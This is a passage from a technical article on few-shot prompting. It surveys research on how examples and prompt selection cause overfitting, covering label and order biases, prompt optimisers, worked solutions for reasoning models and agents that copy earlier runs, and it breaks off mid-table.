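| Overfitting by selection | The text of the prompt | The cases the author checked | Other cases or other models |

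Overfitting by selection is close to the original meaning of the term, because someone fits a prompt to data and can check the result on fresh data. Overfitting to examples involves no fitting, and a narrow reading of the task may even be reasonable when all the examples share a feature.

A prompt can have either fault without the other. A prompt with no examples cannot overfit the model to them, but its author may still have chosen the wording by testing it on too few cases. When a prompt has both faults, overfitting by selection can hide overfitting to examples. If the author takes the test cases from the same source as the examples, the model's narrow reading of the examples will not fail on any test case.

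### A test for overfitting to examples

The definition leads directly to a test. The author collects inputs like the examples and inputs unlike them, runs the prompt with and without its examples, and compares the four scores. Suppose the examples in the shop's prompt are all emails about orders. Such emails make up 70% of the real ones, and the rest concern invoices, job applications and other matters. The results, with invented numbers, could be:

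| Prompt | Emails about orders (70%) | Other emails (30%) | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 94% | 71% | 87.1% |
| Without examples | 88% | 86% | 87.4% |

The last column is a weighted average, for example 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 71 = 87.1. The examples raise the score by 6 points on emails about orders and lower it by 15 on the others, but an author who looked only at the last column would conclude that they make no difference.

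The averages also depend on the mix of inputs. With these figures, the examples raise the average only if fewer than 6 / (6 + 15), or about 29%, of the emails are of the other kind. If that kind made up only 10% of the author's test set, the prompt would average 91.7% with the examples and 87.8% without them.

The group of inputs that differ from the examples has to be large enough to reveal a drop in score. With 100 of them, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone, so a 15-point loss stands out. With 20, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and the author could easily miss the same loss. The author also has to guess which differences matter. Someone who hasn't noticed that all the examples are polite won't sort the test emails by politeness.

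Lower average accuracy is not enough to show overfitting, because examples can also make a model worse on all kinds of input. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them. When the researchers blocked the model's attention from the last token of the prompt to the examples, accuracy rose to 59.3%, so the content of the examples seems to have caused the loss. But the result comes from one compressed model, and it does not show on which inputs accuracy fell.

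*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) does separate the inputs. In one experiment, the prompt contained 16 examples, all built from the same sentence template. On questions built from five other templates, where the spatial logic was reversed, accuracy fell from 7.35% without examples to 3.75% with them. The model could barely do the task either way, so this is weak evidence of how much accuracy a capable model would lose. In several other experiments, examples raised accuracy, mainly by showing the model that the answer had to be a single lowercase word.

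### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can do harm even when all of them are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a model has to classify as positive or negative. Each prompt contained 32 examples, each with an instruction that named the task. The researchers replaced a growing share of the examples with versions in which a small edit changed the sentiment, and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. They repeated every condition with 100 random draws of the examples to replace, and tested the model on ordinary sentences.

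| Model | No examples | 32 original examples | Half reworded | All reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Llama 2 7B did worse with half the examples reworded than with no examples at all, and it did little better than guessing when all of them were reworded. The largest models' performance hardly changed.

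A control experiment tested whether the replacements had simply made the prompt confusing, by replacing the texts of the examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." These did much less damage. With all 32 replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 95.1%, and the newer models lost almost nothing. For the small models, irrelevant sentences were less harmful than correct examples of the right task. Under the Bayesian account, this may be because a sentence about the sun doesn't favor either reading of the task, whereas 32 reviews with a reversed meaning are strong evidence that reversal is part of it.

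Qiu and colleagues distinguish the correctness of an example from its utility, which they define by leaving the example out:

utility of example i = error rate without example i − error rate with it

If a model makes errors on 8% of inputs with all 32 examples and on 7% after one of them is removed, that example has a utility of −1 percentage point. Whether an example is correct depends only on the example and its label, but its utility also depends on the other examples in the prompt and on the inputs the model receives. The same example can therefore help with some inputs and cause errors on others.

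The researchers then derive when a reworded example will be harmful. Let m be the share of the model's total weight on the examples that goes to the reworded ones, and w the weight of one of these. Removing it changes m to

(m − w) / (1 − w)

Removing one reworded example from a set of 32 equally weighted examples, half of them reworded, lowers m from 0.5 to 15/31, or about 0.484. Each reworded example has negative utility for ordinary sentences if errors on them increase with m, and positive utility for reworded sentences if errors on those decrease with m. Most tests won't detect the effect of a 0.016 change in m. Each of the 32 examples can therefore look harmless even when the whole set does a lot of damage, so prompt authors will usually learn more by comparing whole sets.

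The same prompts also provide a real case of the four-score test, because the researchers ran them on reworded test sentences too:

| Model | No examples | 32 original examples | 8 of 32 reworded | All reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 42.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 66.2% | 93.9% |
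| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The original examples raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 96.4% to 100% but lowered it on reworded ones from 93.6% to 48.0%, which is overfitting to examples by the definition above. Qwen3.5 9B scored 100% on ordinary sentences with and without examples, so testing only on those would have missed its 38-point drop on reworded ones. Scores below 50% on a task with two labels suggest that the model systematically followed the wrong cue, perhaps by responding to "wonderful" and ignoring "can't say".

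Some features of the experiment limit how far these results generalize. Every zero-shot score is a multiple of 1/110, so the test set probably contains only about 110 sentences. The researchers turned off the Qwen3.5 models' reasoning mode and limited answers to a single token, so the models could not reason through a sentence before answering. It is also unusual for every example in a prompt to have an edited meaning. But most prompt writers would use original examples, and those caused the largest losses on reworded sentences.

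The effect was smaller in logic. Qiu and colleagues used eight examples with worked reasoning, then added distracting facts and shuffled the premises without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.0% without examples, 57.8% with the original ones and 51.9% with all eight altered, so the altered examples were slightly worse than none. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6% but remained well above its score of 56.5% without examples. Qwen3.5 27B lost half a point. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with no examples (87.3%) than with the original ones (85.9%). On the easiest problems, no model lost more than about a point.

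For mathematics, they added irrelevant numbers to the problems in 16 examples, for instance by giving the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. They tested only the Llama 2 models. On complex problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the examples contained such numbers, while the two larger models did not get worse. On simple problems, the largest model fell from 73.5% to 67.1% and the middle one improved slightly, so larger models were not consistently less affected. Since worked examples contain reasoning as well as answers, a model may also copy the steps.

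### The most frequent label and the last one

Earlier work had found that models are influenced by how often each label appears in the examples and where it appears. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

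They traced much of this to the model's tendencies to give the label that is most frequent among the examples (majority-label bias) and the label that comes last (recency bias). When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, recency outweighed the majority, and the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Both biases also appeared when the model completed facts. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time, and it overused the last two answers most.

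A third bias comes from the training data rather than the prompt. Models favour words that are common on the web, so when GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

A model with majority-label bias in effect reads the task narrowly, treating the proportions of the labels in the examples as part of it. If three of the four emails in the shop's prompt were urgent, the bias would do little harm on a day when three-quarters of the incoming emails were urgent, but would produce many false alarms on other days. Recency bias can't be justified this way, because the author of a classification prompt rarely intends the order of the examples to mean anything.

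Zhao and colleagues found that the biases mostly shift all of a model's probabilities in the same direction, which makes them easy to correct. Their method, contextual calibration, works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but put a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the new one.
2. Record the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability, but with one prompt GPT-3 rated "N/A" positive with a probability of 61.8%.
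3. For each real input, divide the probability of each label by the figure from step 2, and choose the label with the highest result.

With that prompt, if the model rates a review 60% positive and 40% negative, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made results vary less across prompts. For longer outputs, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, so the method is of little use for writing a travel itinerary.

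In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. Calibration made accuracy much higher, but it still varied widely between orders. Adding more examples raised accuracy without reliably reducing the variation. No order worked well on every model. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion. The rankings of the 24 orders on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested had a correlation of only 0.05.

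Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without any additional labelled data. They had the model generate new inputs, ran every order on them, and kept the orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the labels. Across eleven tasks and all the models, this improved accuracy by a relative 13%.

The accuracy of newer models varies less with the order of examples, but the order still matters. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering a set of examples with the effect of replacing the set. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The average standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points across sets, so the order mattered nearly as much as the choice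 of examples. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of examples (1.98). The older GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that Lu and colleagues tested often had standard deviations of around 10 points on film reviews, although the largest GPT-3 model had one of only 0.6.

Li and colleagues could find an order of examples close to the best one using about 250 labelled cases. But an order they chose on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. They did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so how much order matters for the strongest models is still an open question.

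The direction of the effect also depends on the model. When Qiu and colleagues reworded 28 of their 32 examples, Llama 2 7B did worst when the reworded ones came last (58.1%, against 72.9% in a random order), as recency bias would predict. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first (85.2%, against 92.8% when they came last). A rule such as "put the best example last" is therefore unsafe unless it has been tested on the model in use.

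### Varied examples as a remedy

If features shared by the examples narrow the task, the obvious remedy is to vary every feature that does not matter. A single itinerary in prose shows that itineraries do not have to be bulleted lists, even if every other example is one. Like Anthropic's guide, Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends this. It also advises prompt writers to include clear instructions with the examples and warns that too many examples can make a model overfit.

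Qiu and colleagues found that mixing reworded sentences into a prompt's examples helped some models but not others. When 8 of the 32 examples were reworded, Qwen2.5 32B rose from 37.3% to 85.2% on reworded test sentences, passing its zero-shot score, and stayed at 100% on ordinary ones. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 46.1% to 66.2%, which recovered about half of the loss caused by the original examples but was still 18 points below its zero-shot score. Gemma 4 2B got slightly worse. In all three cases the researchers already knew which feature to vary, which is the hard part for someone writing a prompt.

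Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, studied variety in systems that select examples afresh for each input from a large collection. They compared four methods: choosing at random, choosing the examples most similar to the input, choosing similar examples from a subset that they had made as varied as possible, and a compromise. The compromise adds examples one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

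α × similarity to the input + (1 − α) × difference from the examples already chosen

with α = ½. This table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with four examples:

| Task | Random | Most similar | Similar, from a varied subset | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.3% | 94.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| School mathematics | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
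| Database queries | 12.5% | 62.8% | 33.8% | 71.1% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that variety helps more on harder tasks, while similar examples are best for simple classification. The only large gain was on database queries, where the compromise beat choosing similar examples by 8 points and the two most varied methods failed badly. In mathematics, all four methods scored within half a point of one another.

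They also report that varied examples make a system more robust when the examples come from a different source than the inputs. Their results for a set of hard mathematics problems weakly support this. When the examples came from the same set, the most similar ones gave an average accuracy of 48.7% over eight combinations of model and number of examples, and those from the varied subset gave 46.7%. When the examples came from a collection of easier school problems, similar examples gave 47.3% and varied ones 48.2%. (The averages printed in the paper are a third higher because they divide the sum of the eight scores by six.) The definition of overfitting predicts this pattern, but a difference of one point is too small to matter to most prompt authors.

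A fixed prompt is a harder case than the systems in this study because its author has to choose the examples before seeing the input. The author therefore can't pick examples similar to the input, and can prepare for unusual inputs only by varying the examples. But the author can vary only what comes to mind, and Si and colleagues' punctuation experiment showed that even eight examples that contradict an unwanted reading may not rule it out. Varying the examples and running the four-score test is therefore safer than doing either alone.

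### Choosing a prompt on a few cases

Overfitting by selection arises from chance. Suppose an author writes ten prompts that would each be right on 80% of the shop's emails, and tests each prompt on 20 emails. If the errors of different prompts are independent, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will get 18 or more right. The author keeps the best-scoring prompt and expects 93%, but in use it will be right 80% of the time. With 200 test emails, the best score would average only about 84%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same emails, so the best score exaggerates accuracy by less than these figures suggest.

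All ten prompts in this example are equally good, so the author only misjudges the quality of the chosen prompt. If the prompts differ, chance can also make the author choose a worse one. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how often this happens in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They pointed out that researchers who reported good results from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. They called this tuned few-shot learning and compared it with true few-shot learning, where the only examples available for choosing the prompt are the ones in it.

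Their main test used LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes statements of fact, such as where Dante was born. They had an average of about 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, and they gave nine models of the GPT family five examples. They chose a wording by cross-validation, a standard method for small datasets. They hid one of the five examples, measured the probability the model gave to its answer when the prompt contained the other four, and repeated this for each example. They averaged over all 120 orders of the examples so that order would not distort the choice.

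The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. *Ask Me in a Different Way*, a summary of the study, reports that with the largest GPT-3 the chosen wording scored roughly 55%, the average 54% and the best 60%. The method was also unreliable. For most of the smaller models, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance that it would be about 13% worse. With the largest GPT-3, it was sometimes 40% worse. Neither increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

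Base models such as GPT-3 reacted strongly to wording. Performance usually varies less between prompts with clear instructions, like those Pecher and colleagues tested, but smaller differences are harder to detect. If two prompts score around 80% and their errors are independent, it takes about 1,400 test cases for a true difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error. Someone testing prompts on 20 cases can tell a broken prompt from a working one, but can't rank two good ones.

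*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives an example from systems that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Two prompts each answered 16 of 24 development cases correctly, but their scores on 120 new cases differed by more than 8 points.

Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers count every example they used for any decision, report all the prompts they considered, and run the final test only once, without having seen any results on it beforehand. Someone writing a prompt for a product can follow the same rules by setting some cases aside until the prompt is finished. If they change the prompt after seeing the results on these cases, they need new cases to test it.

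### When fresh test cases are not enough

Testing a prompt on fresh cases reveals overfitting by selection only if the scoring is sound and the test conditions match those of real use. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few pairs of inputs and outputs and had it write instructions that could have produced them. They then ran each instruction without examples and kept the most accurate one. On all 24 tasks, the chosen instructions matched or outperformed those written by people.

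When the researchers added examples after the chosen instructions, accuracy fell on three of the tasks: finding a rhyme, naming the larger of two animals and extracting the second letter of a word. They suspected that the instructions had overfitted to being used without examples. On the rhyming task, four of the five best instructions told the model to repeat the input word, which was almost always marked correct, even on the test set, because the scoring accepted every word as a rhyme for itself. Accuracy fell because these instructions conflicted with the examples, which paired different words, such as "sing" and "ring". Selecting instructions with the examples in place gave equal or slightly better results on every task except rhyming.

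Testing the rhyming instruction on more words would not have exposed the problem, which was in the scoring rule. The researchers wanted a different word that rhymes, but their checker did not require the word to be different. The case links overfitting to underspecification, since a search for the best prompt will exploit any requirement that its author forgot to check.

### Prompts that an optimiser has tuned

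Automatic optimisers raise the risk of overfitting by selection, because they try many prompts and often rewrite them in response to individual errors. As *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes, overfitting is common when labelled data are scarce, since a prompt's score on a few cases is a poor estimate of its score on all cases.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe what happens to the text. Each correction adds a rule, so the prompt grows longer and its rules become narrower. In a task that requires counting objects, a broad rule would be to list the items one by one before counting them. A narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables, which fixes one training case and is useless for most others. They measure the problem as

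inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

where scope is the degree to which a rule is relevant to the inputs, from 0 to 1. A prompt of 200 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 20. If it grows to 800 tokens and the scope falls to 0.4, the figure is 480.

Fu and colleagues do not compute this quantity in practice, because nobody can measure scope directly. Instead, a language model classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a single case or a change of style, and only the general rules go into the prompt. On inputs that differed from the training data, this gave accuracy up to 11.8% higher than that of TextGrad, a widely used optimiser. They also note that a tuned prompt may keep doing well on new cases from the same source while failing on harder or slightly different ones. Narrow rules can thus have the same effect as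 narrow examples.

Most optimised prompts still improve results on new cases, but by less than the scores used for selection suggest. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. Outside the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the gains were 15.0 and 8.9 points, and in two of seven runs the tuning score rose while the score on new cases fell. The optimiser could have raised the tuning score by copying tuning cases into the prompt, but 16 of the 19 prompts examined contained none. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt tuned on 24 research tasks raised the score on 500 new tasks, on topics the optimiser had not seen, from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

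A prompt's gain during selection sometimes disappears on new questions or users. In the worst reversal among eight optimiser runs in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a gain of 15.6 points during selection became a loss of 3.2 on new questions. Prompts for mathematics kept their gains in the same study. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), nine versions of a prompt scored about 9 points lower on average on new users than during selection. The version that did best during selection fell from 87.2% to 75.5% on new users, below the median of the nine. The study tested few users, and the differences between its prompts were mostly within the range of chance, so the ranking during selection was close to noise.

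A tuned prompt may also overfit the model it was tuned on. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them unchanged on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat their starting prompts, but generally by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse. *APO-DD* (2026), a study of separating the threads of a group conversation, reports that some prompts with consistent gains on Qwen3.5 9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma 4 12B.

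How much a prompt improves the model it was tuned for does not predict how well it will transfer to others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and tested them on other models with the same puzzles. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13 improved all seven others, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. An author who moves a tuned prompt to a new model should therefore compare it there with the plain prompt it replaced, since the plain prompt may work better on that model.

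## Copying from examples in reasoning, writing and agent tasks

When a model reads its examples too narrowly in a sorting task, it assigns the wrong label. In a long output, it can also copy details from the examples. If the trip adviser's prompt includes a sample itinerary for Rome that warns of a bus strike, the model may repeat that warning in an itinerary for Lisbon.

### Worked solutions that lower accuracy

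DeepSeek had warned that the usual worked examples might lower the scores of its reasoning models. One possible reason was that people had written those examples for weaker models, so the reasoning in them was worse than what newer models produce on their own. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with much better examples, taken from a collection of 114,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, a search program found the most similar questions in the collection, and the researchers put one or more of them, with their solutions, into the prompt.

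They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, that had been trained on R1's output. All five reasoning models did worse with examples than without, including the two trained on R1's output, which should have been best placed to use its solutions. Accuracy kept falling as the researchers added more examples. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, the losses were 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three.

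Some of the loss may be due to the length of the examples. For AIME questions, an example's reasoning and answer averaged about 6,900 tokens, and the researchers limited the whole context to 32,000. Three average examples would leave a model about 11,000 tokens for its own reasoning. The loss from a single example is harder to explain by length.

Wang and colleagues identify two other causes. In one, which they call semantic misguidance, a model treats the new question as the same as the example because the two look alike, and copies steps that don't apply. In their main case, the example asks for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1–8, that differ as little as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new question is about eight-digit numbers that use the same digits once each and are divisible by 22. The model copied the split and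 concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18. Wang and colleagues object that the real conditions are that the last digit is even and the two sums differ by a multiple of 11.

The case is less clear than they suggest, because the model's conclusion is true. The digits 1–8 add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. It cannot exceed (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) − (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 16, and the only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0. The model copied the step and reached a correct statement without giving the reasoning behind it. Its more serious omission was failing to require an even last digit, which rules out half of the remaining numbers. A chemistry case illustrates copying better. The example and the new question both asked the model to arrange compounds in order, and the model applied the example's simple ranking rule to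 a different kind of reaction, where the rule has exceptions.

The other cause is that models fail to apply a solution's strategy to a new question. One worked example turns an abstract rule into an explicit list of neighbouring pairs that may not occur together. The new question has eight people choosing from sixteen chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The model should have listed the forbidden groups, which here are any three chairs in a row. Instead it kept the rule about pairs and required that no two people sit side by side, which allows only 9 sets of chairs, while the actual rule allows 2,907. In a physics question, a model left out the correction for time dilation, although the example had spelled out that step, and so underestimated how far a particle travels before it decays.

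Wang and colleagues illustrate both causes with selected cases but do not count how often each occurs, so the size of the losses is better established than the explanation for them.

### Extracting the insight and hiding the solution

With the question x and the examples D in the prompt, the probability that a model writes the reasoning z and the answer y is

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

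The examples influence both the reasoning and the answer. Wang and colleagues first removed them from the answering step. The model wrote its reasoning with an example in the prompt, then answered from the question and the reasoning alone. This gave better results than keeping the example throughout, but worse results than using no example at all. Part of the damage therefore occurs in the reasoning and part when the model writes its answer.

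Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the example's solution out of the reasoning:

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and lists similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads the example's solution and writes down the strategies that are likely to transfer.
3. It solves the new question with the help of those notes. The prompt at this stage still contains the example's question, but no longer its solution.

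With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34% to 48%, and that of OpenAI's o1-mini by 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues also compared the method on open models with two ways of using extra computation without any example:

| Method (AIME 2025) | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 14B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no example | 42.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Most common of three answers, no example | 46.7% | 51.3% | 39.3% |
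| Model criticises and revises its answer, no example | 45.3% | 56.7% | 34.7% |
| Notes extracted from an example | 48.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% |

The notes scored 4 to 6 points higher than a single attempt but only 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than a vote among three attempts. The gain over the vote is less than one question, since AIME 2025 has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. On the 14B model, self-criticism did better than the notes. A longer version of the method, in which the model also revises its reasoning several times, scored slightly below a vote among 32 attempts on all three models. On GPQA, the notes improved on a single attempt by at most 2 points. Much of the benefit may come from the additional computation, and there is only weak evidence that the examples themselves contribute anything.

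Closely matched examples lowered accuracy when models saw them in full, but did no harm once the models had reduced them to a few notes. The losses therefore came from the text of the solutions rather than the choice of examples, either because the models copied specific steps or because the solutions were so long.

### Examples of whole tasks

An agent is a model that works in steps, taking an action, receiving the result and then deciding what to do next. An example for an agent is usually a record of a complete run, so there is a lot to copy. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) provides early evidence that agents depend on such records. ReAct is a method from 2022 in which an agent alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions. Its original tests used AlfWorld, a text game set in a house, with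 tasks such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The game has six kinds of task, and the prompt always contained two examples of the same kind as the new task.

Verma and colleagues changed which examples the agent saw. They expected a capable agent to cope with the change, because all six kinds of task use the same rooms and many of the same actions. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

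| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same kind | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One of the same kind, one of another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Two of another kind | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere, GPT-3.5 Instruct completed 52% of one-object tasks but only 9% of two-object tasks. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better. The content of the thoughts mattered less. When the researchers replaced them with a stock phrase with no information about the task, the three GPT models did about as well as before or better, but Claude's success rate fell to 30%.

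A prompt with six examples, one for each kind of task, worked about as well as two examples of the right kind on the three models whose limits it fitted. The agents could apparently pick out the relevant example but not adapt an irrelevant one. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. Verma and colleagues also did not test prompts without examples, so it is unclear whether examples of another kind did harm or just didn't help. The models are now more than two years old.

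Newer agents still copy details from old runs. In *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on 2,391 tasks in simulated websites, office software and phone apps. A search program gave each agent a record of an earlier successful run. The new tasks often needed the same procedure but with different people, files or dates, so an agent that followed the record too closely could send a message to the old recipient. The prompts described the record as advice, not as steps to replay.

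Agents given the full record completed 51.6% of tasks. When the model first turned the record into a short note for the new task, listing the procedure to keep, the conditions under which it applies, the details to look up again and a final check, agents completed 62.3% and used about half as many tokens. The advantage was larger when the records were long or the details had changed a lot. This method is close to Wang and colleagues' method of extracting insights, and here the gain is too large to be chance. However, the researchers built the new tasks by keeping a procedure and changing its details, which is the situation the note was designed for.

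### An agent's own history as examples

An agent's context fills up with its own earlier actions and their results. This text has the form of a few-shot prompt, although nobody wrote it as one. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs that models treat it as one. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next. When a model wrote the tenth word of a reply, for instance, it gave unusual weight to words around the tenth position in its previous replies. This weight grew as the history became longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

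They then shortened the history in three ways and measured average scores over eight environments, including AlfWorld, online shopping and games:

| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Periodic cuts to one round | Periodic cuts plus a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

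Adding a summary of the deleted rounds did not improve results on average, so most of the gain seems to come from removing the old replies. But some tasks need the history. In AlfWorld, GPT-4o mini scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 when it was periodically cut.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured the copying in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave Qwen3.5 9B programming problems along with ten of its own earlier attempts at each problem, and had it write 500 new programs in each condition. They counted a new program as a repeat if it had the same structure as one of the ten earlier attempts.

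| What the prompt contained | Repeats |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| The problem and ten attempts | 34.3% |
| The same, with each attempt's true test score | 30.5% |
| The same, with every attempt scored zero | about 27% |
| True scores and an instruction not to repeat the attempts | about 30% |
| Written summaries of the attempts | about 12% |

The first row shows how often the model repeated a program by chance, without seeing it. Showing the model earlier attempts doubled that rate, and neither marking them all as failures nor forbidding repetition had much effect. Putting the best attempt last in the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, which resembles the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. Seeing earlier attempts also raised the model's average score, and the gain was nearly as large when the researchers reversed the scores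 so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best. Kwon and colleagues compare their results with those of Min and colleagues, who found that random labels did little harm.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the effect of the copied text from that of the failure message. He studied what happens when an agent calls a tool, the call fails, and both the call and the error message go into the context. The change in the log-probability of making the same call again has two parts:

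total change = change from having the call in the context + change from learning that it failed

To measure the first part, he paired the call with a neutral reply that did not indicate success or failure. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The presence of the call's exact text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message sometimes lowered the call's probability, but by far too little to offset the increase.

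Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt altogether was the worst option. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 because it restored the context in which the model had made the mistake. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and much stronger ones may be better at using error messages. But larger models can repeat calls too. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B proposed a tool call it had already made in about 70% of tasks in one benchmark, even when a program refused such calls and returned the earlier result. Further training to break out of loops lowered that share to 13.6%.

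An agent's record of what failed is therefore best kept as a description. The prompt's author often can't control this, because the software around the model decides what goes into the context.

### Metaphors, outlines and ideas

In creative writing there is no correct answer to copy, but examples can still narrow what a model writes. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied this with metaphors. They gave base models a list of three metaphors followed by an unfinished one, such as "Time is", and drew 100 continuations for each prompt. In one test, they varied how familiar the three examples were and recorded the images that the model chose for time:

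| The three examples | River | Thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (such as a rollercoaster or a storm) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Less common but sensible (such as a library or a kettle) | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| One familiar, one less common, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |

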